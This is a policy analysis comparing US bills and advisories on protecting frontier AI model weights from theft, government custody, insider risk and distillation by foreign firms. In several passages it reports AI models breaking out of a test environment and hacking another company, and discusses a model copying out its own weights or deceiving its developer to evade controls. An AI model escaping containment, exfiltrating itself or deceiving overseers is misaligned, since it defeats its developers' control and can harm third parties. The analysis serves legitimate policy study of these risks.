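Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, presented his bill on July 21 as part of a larger AI package. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the package would create the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release.

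Section 3(c) of the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) requires a developer to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The access covers the weights and the configuration files and software needed to run the model. The word "weights" appears nowhere else in the bill's 47 pages.

The NSA could not stop a developer from releasing a model. It would share security guidance based on its tests, but the developer could ignore that guidance. King & Spalding points out that the bill does not require the developer to wait for the tests before release, or specify what happens if the NSA has not finished them after 21 days.

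The bill is not entirely clear about whether the developer would have to hand over a copy of the weights. Letting NSA staff work with the weights on the company's own servers might count as making access available. But those servers already have the software needed to run the model, so the drafters probably included that software in the bill because they expected the NSA to use its own machines. King & Spalding seems to read the bill this way too, since it advises developers to prepare for "secure transfer of sensitive model assets".

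The NSA would have good reasons to want a copy of the weights. If it ran classified tests on a company's servers, the company's engineers might see the questions, which could reveal what the government knows about weapons or hacking. Testers who hold the weights can also fine-tune a model to remove its refusals and find out what a thief could do with it. An ordinary customer account may not allow that kind of fine-tuning.

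The duty applies only to models that a developer puts on the market. The NSA would have no right to see a model that a company used only internally, even if its weights were more valuable than those of any model on the market.

### Advice for developers

S. 5061 would not require developers to protect their weights. It would give them advice from two sources, and it would also give some of them intelligence about foreign threats.

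The first source is a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST. The board would recommend cybersecurity measures to developers and give them methods for assessing the risk from employees with access to their AI systems. This is the closest the bill comes to addressing a case like Linwei Ding's. NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would choose members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would need top-secret clearances and would receive intelligence on cyber threats, so they could base their advice on what state hackers do. The board would have to first meet within 120 days of enactment, but the bill sets no date for its recommendations.

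The second source is section 7, "Security of artificial intelligence systems and laboratories". It gives CISA 90 days to start a process in which companies and other interested parties develop best practices on supply-chain risks. They would have to consider foreign attempts to break into developers' systems to steal technology, copy a model's abilities through distillation, or sabotage the model. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the process.

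Section 7 would also set up a pilot programme, lasting at least three years, in which the NSA shares intelligence about foreign threats with companies that supply AI or the infrastructure behind it to the government. Much of the text matches the pilot in S. 4615, the Senate intelligence bill for 2027, with a few improvements. Suppliers to any federal agency could join, whereas S. 4615 covers only those that supply the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. S. 5061 also replaces S. 4615's odd requirement that participants be citizens with a requirement that they be "United States persons", a legal term that normally includes companies.

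Participants could use the intelligence only to protect the supply chains of models that the government buys. Read strictly, this limit would stop a company from using a warning to protect an unreleased model that no agency had bought. In practice, a security team that learned how a foreign group was breaking in could hardly ignore that when defending its other servers.

Like S. 4615, the bill bars the sharing programme from setting standards or best practices. Companies might share more about their weaknesses if they knew the programme could not turn what they said into rules. The bill also protects them from lawsuits over the information they share and exempts that information from public-records laws. But the NSA, which probably knows more than any other agency about the hackers most likely to steal weights, could not use the programme to tell participants what defences they should have.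 It would have to work through CISA's process or the NIST board, and developers could ignore the advice from either.

Reporting a theft of weights would also be voluntary. NIST would have a year to set up a way for companies, public bodies and researchers to report AI security incidents, and would publish an anonymised database. Weight theft would very likely qualify as an incident. But the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours.

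### The government's copy

Once the NSA had a copy of a model, a thief could steal the weights from the agency as well as from the developer. S. 5061 addresses this risk by directing the NSA to provide "secure" access to models in a "secure environment", but it defines neither term.

The executive order is more specific about the government's obligations, even though it may involve less sensitive access:

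| | Executive Order 14409 | S. 5061 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes |
| What they provide | Access to the model | Access to the model, including its weights |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | At least 21 days before the model goes on the market |
| Security conditions for the government | Cybersecurity, insider-risk and confidentiality requirements | A "secure environment" for testing |
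| Limits on how the government uses the model | To be set in the framework | None stated |
| When access ends | After no more than 30 days | No end date |

The lack of an end date may be the most serious omission. If the NSA keeps its copy of a model instead of deleting it after, say, three weeks of testing, the copy is exposed for years rather than weeks, and the agency would gradually build up a collection of models from every frontier developer.

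The bill contains much stricter rules for the government's own secrets. Companies in the intelligence-sharing pilot could not disclose what the NSA told them and could use it only for approved purposes. The NSA would have to write policies on how they handled, stored and passed on the material, with audits to check compliance. The bill has no matching rules for weights that companies give the government. Its exemptions from public-records laws cover voluntary incident reports and information shared under section 7, but not the weights, which companies would provide under section 3. The public is unlikely to get hold of weights this way, because existing law already exempts trade secrets from public-records requests and makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without authorisation, though Warner's drafters evidently thought that other sensitive information needed explicit protection.

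Many people outside the NSA could also work with the models. The agency would have to open its test-bed to operators of critical infrastructure and to the companies that build or maintain their information systems, so that they could see how a new model might affect those systems before its release. Other federal agencies could pay to use the test-bed, and independent experts could get subsidised access. This is a sensible way to let a power company prepare for a model that is good at hacking, but it means the NSA could not protect the weights by denying outsiders all use of the models. The safest arrangement would probably be to let outsiders send requests to the model without giving them access to the files. The bill leaves that decision to the agency.

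Giving the government a second copy of a model's weights raises the risk of theft proportionally more when the developer guards its own copy well. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a model from its developer in a given year and a 2% chance of stealing it from the NSA. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8%, so the NSA's copy adds little. But if the developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the total is about 3%, and the NSA's copy accounts for most of it. A single break-in at the NSA could also expose several companies' models, which would make the agency a more attractive target than any one developer.

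The NSA's copy may be the safer one. The agency has cleared staff, classified networks and long experience of foreign espionage. It would not have to serve paying customers, so it could keep the weights off the internet, which RAND noted is hard for companies. General federal security rules would also apply to its systems, and the June order directed officials to prioritise the cyber defence of the government's national security systems.

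Still, the NSA has lost secrets before. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied many classified documents in 2013. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, and within weeks other people used one in WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware attack. A stolen model that was good at finding software flaws could lead to similar attacks.

Another difficulty is that the NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence, and S. 5061 would not expressly limit it to testing the models it receives. A developer might reasonably worry that the NSA would keep a capable model for its own operations. The more offices that used the model, the harder it would be to protect.

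The NSA might also find a flaw during testing that would let someone steal or manipulate the model. The government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a company about a software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence purposes. Section 6 of the Senate bill would have agencies evaluate whether that process can handle flaws in AI systems, including those that allow model theft. The NSA would have to share "relevant guidance" from its tests, but the bill does not expressly require it to disclose every flaw it finds.

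The bill also would not require the NSA to tell a developer if someone stole its weights from the government. A short amendment could fix most of these problems by limiting the NSA to testing and requiring it to log every use, delete the weights by a fixed date, and notify the developer promptly of any breach.

### Evaluators inside the company

The government can avoid holding a copy of a model's weights by sending evaluators to the company. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, so the draft would cover models that Warner's bill leaves out.

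This arrangement is better for weight security, because the files could stay on the developer's machines, behind existing defences. Some risk would remain, because each evaluator with deep access would be another insider whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit, and a company might have less control over government staff than over its own. Evaluators might also need a classified room on site to run tests that the company's engineers could not see. The draft could still lead to government copies of the weights if some tests were possible only in a federal facility.

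Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed too dangerous. The standards could include weight security if regulators treated theft as a safety problem. The sponsors have mostly talked about other dangers, and their November 19 announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention theft by outsiders. It promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A model that can break out of a test environment might also be able to copy its own weights, so standards written to contain models could also make theft harder.

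Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced his MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to obtain approval before releasing the most advanced models, much as the four senators proposed in April 2024. His September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Like the FRONTIER Act, his bill relies on independent verification organizations to evaluate models. Private evaluators might not need to send the government a copy of the weights, but they would have to keep their own access secure. An on-site rule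 like the one for the FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors would prevent evaluators from making another set of copies.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, also calls for independent examiners inside companies. It compares them to the Pentagon staff who monitor weapons production in defence contractors' factories. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to jointly define and publish hazard levels for AI, each with required safeguards.

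A scale of this kind could be a good basis for weight security. The government could, for example, require RAND's level 3 defences for a moderately dangerous model and level 5 for the most dangerous ones. Developers would then spend the most on protecting the weights that could do the most harm.

But the paper bases its hazard levels on scales that deal mainly with accidents. Biosafety levels specify how a laboratory should keep a pathogen from infecting its staff or escaping, and the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories reflect how much damage an accidental release could do. The government has separate security rules against the theft of dangerous pathogens or nuclear material. The paper's levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, all of which concern what a model might do or help someone do. Officials who copied the older scales too closely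 could write detailed rules for containing a model and leave others to protect it from theft.

### Models the government keeps off the market

If the government blocks the release of a dangerous model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and thieves can infer from the decision that they are worth stealing. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft would both allow the government to prevent a release, so to work as intended, both would need strong rules on how developers store the weights. Without such rules, developers could decide how well to protect models considered too dangerous to release.

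The Senate's September 2026 negotiations raise the same problem. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, Stan described a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a "duty of care" for AI companies. A duty to take reasonable steps against harm could cover the security of weights, because careless storage makes a dangerous model easier to steal and misuse. But courts or regulators would have to decide what counted as reasonable, perhaps only after a theft.

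The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including the clause on weights in California's SB 53.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bill, which dates from September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and let it ask developers for their weights, code and training data. The department is a plausible custodian because it already guards nuclear weapons secrets. But as with Warner's bill, handing over the weights could create a second copy for thieves to target.

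Other proposals that month included the American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, and a bill to create an AI Safety Board, which Senator Ted Cruz blocked.

Theft of weights was not prominent in the public argument for legislation. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and their allies also asked for mandatory independent audits, and complained that nobody outside the companies could tell whether the companies were keeping their commitments on "security and safety". They did not specifically ask for rules to protect weights. Like the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, they argued mainly from cases of models escaping control.

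## Which attackers and which kinds of theft do the bills have in mind?

Most of the proposals focus on foreign governments. The playbook bills also cover companies and criminals with enough resources, and the two House texts from Obernolte and Trahan cover anyone who accesses the weights without permission. The publicly reported cases from 2025 and 2026 rarely resemble a spy agency breaking into a company. In the largest, US agencies say Chinese AI companies used customer accounts to copy the abilities of American models. In another, OpenAI's own models broke out of a test. Section 6601, the only one of these texts that has become law, does not clearly cover either case.

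### Ways to steal a model

Someone who breaks into a developer's network can copy the weight files directly. An insider, who already has access to the files or works alongside people who do, can take a copy or let someone else in. Side-channel attacks are less direct, because they infer secrets from signals such as power use.

In extraction, or distillation, the attacker doesn't take the weights but trains a new model, with its own weights, on the original's answers. The new model probably has only some of the original's abilities, but it costs much less to develop. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that developers also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The objection is to distilling a model without its owner's consent.

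A model could also copy out its own weights, the danger MIRI raised in 2024, without any human thief.

### Who counts as an attacker

H.R. 3919 has the broadest definition of theft. It covers any unauthorised acquisition, replication or appropriation of advanced AI "through any means", from cyberattacks to the exploitation of public interfaces. The thief must be a "threat actor", which the bill defines as "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors capable of technology theft". The bill does not define "highly resourced". A company the size of Alibaba would qualify and a rich ransomware gang might, but a small start-up might not. The definition does not require the attacker to be foreign or hostile to the United States, so it would also cover an allied government or an American competitor.

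S. 3202 repeats the House definition of theft and adds sabotage to what a threat actor might do. The bill requires the guidance to focus on theft or sabotage by "foreign threat actors", but its definition of a threat actor does not include the word "foreign". The NSA could therefore have argued for or against covering a domestic criminal gang.

The enacted text, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), covers only "nation-state adversaries", a term it does not define. Allied governments, which also spy on American companies, presumably don't count. The NSA's main duty under the section is to write guidance against "technology theft". Congress took that phrase from the playbook bills but left out their definition. Sabotage appears only in the list of things the NSA must examine.

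Section 7 of S. 5616 names no attacker. The bill's findings mention that terrorists and adversarial states might misuse a model, but not that they might steal one.

Senator Warner's S. 5061 uses different definitions for different programmes. Section 7, on intelligence sharing and best practices, mostly concerns "foreign entities of concern", meaning foreign adversary countries and any entity that they control or direct. The section expressly covers attempts to extract a model's capabilities or to sabotage the model. The bill's definition of a security incident, which NIST would use for voluntary reports, does not specify an attacker. It covers events that materially increase the risk of an unauthorised party extracting information about how an AI system behaves, or that make it easier to manipulate the system and undermine its security.

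The June draft of the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act also define an event without specifying an attacker, so their rules on unauthorised access to weights apply whoever is responsible. Both also count loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, although neither defines loss of control. The FRONTIER Act adds a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bill also includes changes to the weights, so sabotage of the weights would count, although the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), omits such changes from its list of incidents.

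### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to five cases. If the playbook bills or section 6601 cover a case, the NSA should write advice about the danger, while if the FRONTIER Act covers it, the developer must report the incident.

| | Foreign intelligence service breaks in | Employee steals weights for a foreign rival | Criminal gang breaks in | Foreign company extracts abilities through a public interface | Model copies out its own weights |
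|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3919 | Yes | If the rival is highly resourced | If the gang is highly resourced | If the company is highly resourced | Probably not |
| S. 3202 | Yes | If the rival is highly resourced | If highly resourced; unclear for a domestic gang | If the company is highly resourced | Probably not |
| Section 6601 (law) | If the state is an adversary | Only if an adversary state is behind it | Only if an adversary state is behind it | Unclear, and only if an adversary state is behind it | No |
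| S. 5616, section 7 | CISA would decide | CISA would decide | CISA would decide | CISA would decide | CISA would decide |
| June draft and FRONTIER Act, incident definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| S. 5061, section 7 | If the state is a listed adversary | If a listed adversary controls or directs the rival | If a listed adversary controls or directs the gang | If a listed adversary controls or directs the company | No |
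| S. 5061, incident definitions | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Probably | Probably, as a safety incident |

The last column is the hardest to fill in for the playbook bills. A model that copied itself without permission would fit the House bill's definition of theft, which includes unauthorised replication by any means. But a threat actor must commit the theft, and a model does not fit easily under "highly resourced actors". The bill lists autonomy among the abilities that would make a stolen model a grave threat, so its sponsors did consider autonomous models, but only as targets of theft.

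Extraction is the main gap in the House incident definition, because it doesn't involve access to the weights. The June draft might have covered it, since that draft also counted "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could have included a developer's failed defences against extraction. The FRONTIER Act replaced that item with actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which would not cover a rival using extraction to build a cheaper chatbot.

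### Extraction through customer accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the company made a similar accusation against people linked to Alibaba's AI lab. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day but only about 26 a day per account, which would not stand out much from a busy customer's use.

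Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and was asking Washington for protection while investors weighed its planned share sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). But the government has since made much the same accusation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named those four developers and two more, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, getting around regional restrictions partly through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations".

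Some details of the advisory deserve caution. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the accounts from the agencies and Anthropic do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

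The campaigns support the broad definition in the playbook bills because the alleged attackers are large companies that used public interfaces. Most of the access was plainly unauthorised if the accounts were fraudulent. The agencies also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. That may break the seller's terms of use, but the playbook bills do not settle whether a paying customer who breaks the terms is committing theft.

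Section 6601 and S. 5061 fit these cases less well because both concern attackers with a state behind them. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but a government can know what a company is doing without controlling or directing it. S. 5061 mentions model extraction more explicitly than any of the other bills, yet it might not cover the best-documented examples. The head of the national counterintelligence centre and the FBI's counterintelligence chief could close this gap in the intelligence-sharing programme, because they may add "any other relevant information" to what the NSA shares. It would be more reliable to borrow the broader test in section 811 of the Senate intelligence bill for 2027, which does not depend on state control.

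Although section 6601 is narrowly worded, the NSA still helped write advice about companies. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell developers to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to share what they learn with other model developers and cloud companies. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected extractors to make those answers less useful for training. These measures would not keep a thief away from the weight files, so a law that covers both extraction and the copying of files has to produce two largely separate sets of defences.

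### Insiders and break-ins

Linwei Ding's case began before 2025, but it helps show how the definitions treat insiders. If he had taken weights while a Chinese start-up was courting him, the House incident definition would have covered the theft regardless of his motives. H.R. 3919 and S. 3202 list insider threats, but a start-up might not count as "highly resourced". Section 6601 and section 7 of S. 5061 would require a link to a state, which the court found missing in Ding's case.

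The NIST board's work on employee risk under S. 5061 would avoid this problem because it would apply no matter who the employee might be working for.

There is much less public evidence about break-ins. No developer appears to have confirmed that a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang stole the weights of a closed frontier model in 2025 or 2026. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that no such theft happened, since a victim might not notice one or might not want to disclose it. The drafters' concern about state hackers rests on those hackers' record against other targets and on expert judgement, not on a known theft of frontier weights.

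### Models that break out

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). The company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026).

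Breaking out of a test is different from copying weights, so the incident is only a partial example of the fifth case. But it makes that case more plausible, because a model would need similar skills to get out of the developer's network and find a place to put the copy.

The NSA texts would not clearly have covered the incident, but the FRONTIER Act probably would have. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill by a self-described non-lawyer, argues that any model that escapes its test environment has evaded its developer's control, and that the developer would have to report the escape even if nobody was harmed. That is the natural reading of "loss of control", though a developer could dispute it until a regulation or court defined the phrase. Under this reading, the bill's 72-hour deadline would have applied to OpenAI.

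The incident also suggests that one company's model could steal another company's weights, a possibility the drafters of the playbook bills seem not to have considered. OpenAI is certainly highly resourced, but calling it the thief would be a stretch if nobody there intended the theft. The House definition avoids this problem because the victim would only have to show that someone or something had gained unauthorised access to its frontier model's weights.

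Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Developers would have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. A shutdown order could stop a model on the developer's own servers but would do little about a copy the model had already put on someone else's servers.

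### Should a law name the attacker?

It makes sense for an incident-reporting rule not to specify the attacker, because a company that finds an unexplained copy of its weights may not know for months who made it. The three agencies publicly named DeepSeek in September 2026, almost two years after they say its campaign began. If developers had to report only thefts by foreign states, they could delay reporting until they had proof of who was responsible, which they might never get.

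No defence can stop every attacker, so a security standard depends on which attackers it is meant to stop. S. 5616 left that choice to CISA. Section 321 of the June draft would have the Government Accountability Office report to Congress on how companies protect the weights of highly capable models, and judge whether that protection is "sufficient" to mitigate the models' risks and prevent data theft. The draft also does not specify whose attacks the protection should withstand. The auditors would have to decide that themselves, and two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

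Naming only states as attackers sets a clear and demanding standard. Leaving out criminal gangs matters less than it might seem, at least for break-ins, because defences that can stop a foreign intelligence service should also stop a gang. But few developers could build such defences soon. A company that could protect itself only against gangs would need advice on what to do first, and section 6601 does not require the NSA to provide any.

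Strong defences against foreign hackers do not necessarily help against other kinds of theft. The definition in H.R. 3919 handles this better than the others because it covers capable attackers without limiting them to states, and it allows for any method. To cover all five cases, it would need to make clear that smaller rivals and gangs count as capable attackers, and to include a model that acts without its developer's permission.

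## Which assets, models and companies would be covered?

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they secure model weights, but not their other secrets. The playbook bills also cover architectures and research methods, and the Senate version adds training data, though both versions would produce only advice. Some proposals use the computing power that went into training to determine whose models are covered, while others let an agency decide which abilities are dangerous. S. 5616, the FRONTIER Act and S. 5061 would all impose some binding requirements on developers, but each fails to cover either small models with dangerous abilities or some models that developers have not released.

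### Weights and other secrets

| | Weights | Architecture and research insights | Training data | Computing systems and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Yes | CISA would decide | CISA would decide | CISA would decide |
| H.R. 3919 | Yes | Yes | Not named | Data centres |
| S. 3202 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 6601 (law) | Implied | Implied | Implied | Yes, but undefined |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if nonpublic | No | No | No |

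The FRONTIER Act, or *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has the narrowest and clearest definition. It covers only a frontier model's trained weights, not training code or notes on failed experiments.

S. 3202 has the broadest scope. Its definition of "artificial intelligence supply chain" includes training and test data, the computing environments where models train and run, and any other component needed to train or maintain "any" AI system, so it is not limited to frontier models.

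Section 6601 does not define the supply chain. Both playbook bills would have had the NSA identify components that would "meaningfully contribute" to an attacker's progress, but Congress dropped "meaningfully", a useful limit, from the enacted text. Almost anything a developer owns would contribute something, including the design of its cooling system, so the NSA has to set its own priorities.

### Why research insights are worth stealing

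H.R. 3919 lists "core algorithmic insights" among the things a thief might take. It does not define the term, which would naturally cover methods that get more capability from the same computing power, such as a better way to select training data or keep a very large training run stable.

Suppose one such method cuts the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third (the figures here are invented). A rival with enough computing power for 5 × 10^25 operations could then train a model that would otherwise have needed 1.5 × 10^26. The rival could use the method again on its next model, whereas stolen weights are a copy of one model that will soon be out of date. Even a list of failed experiments would save the rival the expense of repeating them.

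A company that watches for large file transfers would not notice the theft of a method that fits on one page. But, as Mahmood points out, research secrets often take more work to exploit than weights. A terrorist group could do a lot of harm with the weights but would get little from a training method, whereas a foreign government with its own AI industry might prefer the method. This may be why the FRONTIER Act, which deals with catastrophic risk, covers only weights, while the playbook bills, whose sponsors worried about China, cover more than weights.

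The bills differ in how they treat information like the files Linwei Ding took, which described Google's training platform. H.R. 3919 would have had the NSA consider such information, since its "core insights" include the engineering of advanced systems. S. 3202 covers it by including the computing environments used for training. A framework under the FRONTIER Act would not have to mention it.

A binding duty has to be clear, which favors a short list of covered assets. A company can count the people who can open its weight files, but it can't easily decide which of its researchers' ideas are "core", and strict rules on ideas would restrict what those researchers could publish or discuss. A long list does little harm in voluntary advice, but it is more of a problem in S. 5616, where binding standards would have covered weights and also "other sensitive information", which the bill did not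 define.

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed studying a much stricter approach. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026), offered to the 2027 defence bill, would have the Pentagon prepare strategies to protect weights, core insights and other sensitive technical information, and review how the Energy Department handles Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. Such data is secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private company's employee. The same principle could make a company's own AI discovery a government secret. The amendment would only have the Pentagon "potentially" draw on these practices.

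### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

S. 5616, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. S. 5616 would also require owners to report any "covered data center", which it defines by a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a data centre would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs achieve much less than their chips' theoretical maximum. At 40% of that maximum, the run would take 29 days.

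The smallest data centre on the government's list could train a model just over the threshold in about a month. A data centre with 90% of that capacity would stay off the list and need about 32 days. This would matter little for weight security, because the developer's duty depends on the model, not on where it was trained.

The bill also does not specify the numerical precision for its computing threshold, which could change the list a good deal because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The threshold is therefore about 100,000 of these chips at 16-bit precision, or 50,000 at 8-bit.

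The same figures give a rough idea of what it costs to train a covered model. An H100 at 40% use would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments. A well-funded company could pay that, but universities and most start-ups could not.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, projected in 2025 that about 10 notable models would pass 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. An exact count is hard to make because many developers do not publish their training figures. If the projection is roughly right, that threshold, which senators in 2024 expected only future models to reach, will cover a large group of models by 2030.

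### What a computing threshold misses

The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, because a small model distilled from a large one can keep much of the large one's ability. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning together, so a company could not stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But the bill does not clearly count the larger model's training toward the total for a model distilled from it. A thief might find the smaller model more useful, because it takes less computing power to run.

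Specialised models are another gap. S. 5616 covers models designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or hacking, but only above the same 10^26 threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models, so it would exclude specialised biology models of any size.

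Officials would have little power to correct this. Under S. 5616, the Commerce Secretary would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, but Congress would have to enact them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary change the thresholds by regulation, but only to raise them. Raising them could exclude ordinary models that cross the current thresholds as training gets cheaper. But if better methods made a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds to cover it, despite being required to take such advances into account.

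### Revenue and spending

Obernolte and Trahan also sort developers by size, and they changed the tests between June and July.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Period measured | Previous calendar year | Previous 36 months |
| Frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue | No financial minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
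| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the June draft with state laws, identifies the revenue test for ordinary frontier developers as one of the draft's changes to the state model. Under that test, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold almost nothing would not have been a frontier developer, so it would not have had to report a theft of its weights. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by requiring every frontier developer to report such thefts.

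The same start-up would still be exempt from the rule on protecting weights, which applies only to large developers, meaning those that meet both financial tests. A company that spent $5 billion on AI in three years and earned $40 million would not have to write a framework, although its weights might be as valuable to a thief as those of an established rival. Requiring either test instead of both would cover that company, but also companies with modest AI budgets and large sales of something else. Using only the spending test would be simpler.

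For companies with revenue, the July threshold is much lower: $50 million over three years, or less than $17 million a year, compared with $500 million in a single year under the June draft. In practice, the $1 billion spending test would determine whether most companies are covered. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, described its targets as "the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

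Both texts count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so that a rich parent company cannot avoid coverage by using a small subsidiary. But they define an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary", whereas legal definitions of this kind normally cover direct control too. A parent that owned its AI subsidiary directly might argue that its own revenue did not count, which is surely not what the sponsors intended.

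The tests also cover only companies that train models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or started to. A cloud provider that stores someone else's weights would have no duty of its own, though the developer could impose one by contract. A company that buys a frontier model from a bankrupt developer and runs it unchanged would apparently have no duty either. A large developer would have to update its registration with the Commerce Department when it transferred ownership of a model, so the department might at least know where the weights had gone.

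S. 5616 has no revenue threshold, only a general statement that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the market. A small developer with a large enough model would have had to meet the same standards as Google, unless CISA wrote easier ones for it.

### Tests based on what a model can do

Both playbook bills cover advanced AI with abilities that the NSA's director determines would pose "a grave national security threat" if an attacker acquired or stole it. The examples in H.R. 3919 are systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement. OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, so the NSA would find it hard to argue that no current system is covered.

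This test would cover a small distilled model that a computing threshold missed. But developers would have little certainty about which models are covered, because neither bill requires the NSA to publish its decisions or provides a way to challenge them. That uncertainty is tolerable when the NSA is only giving advice. Section 6601 still provides for advice but omits the test, so the NSA may write about any AI it considers "advanced".

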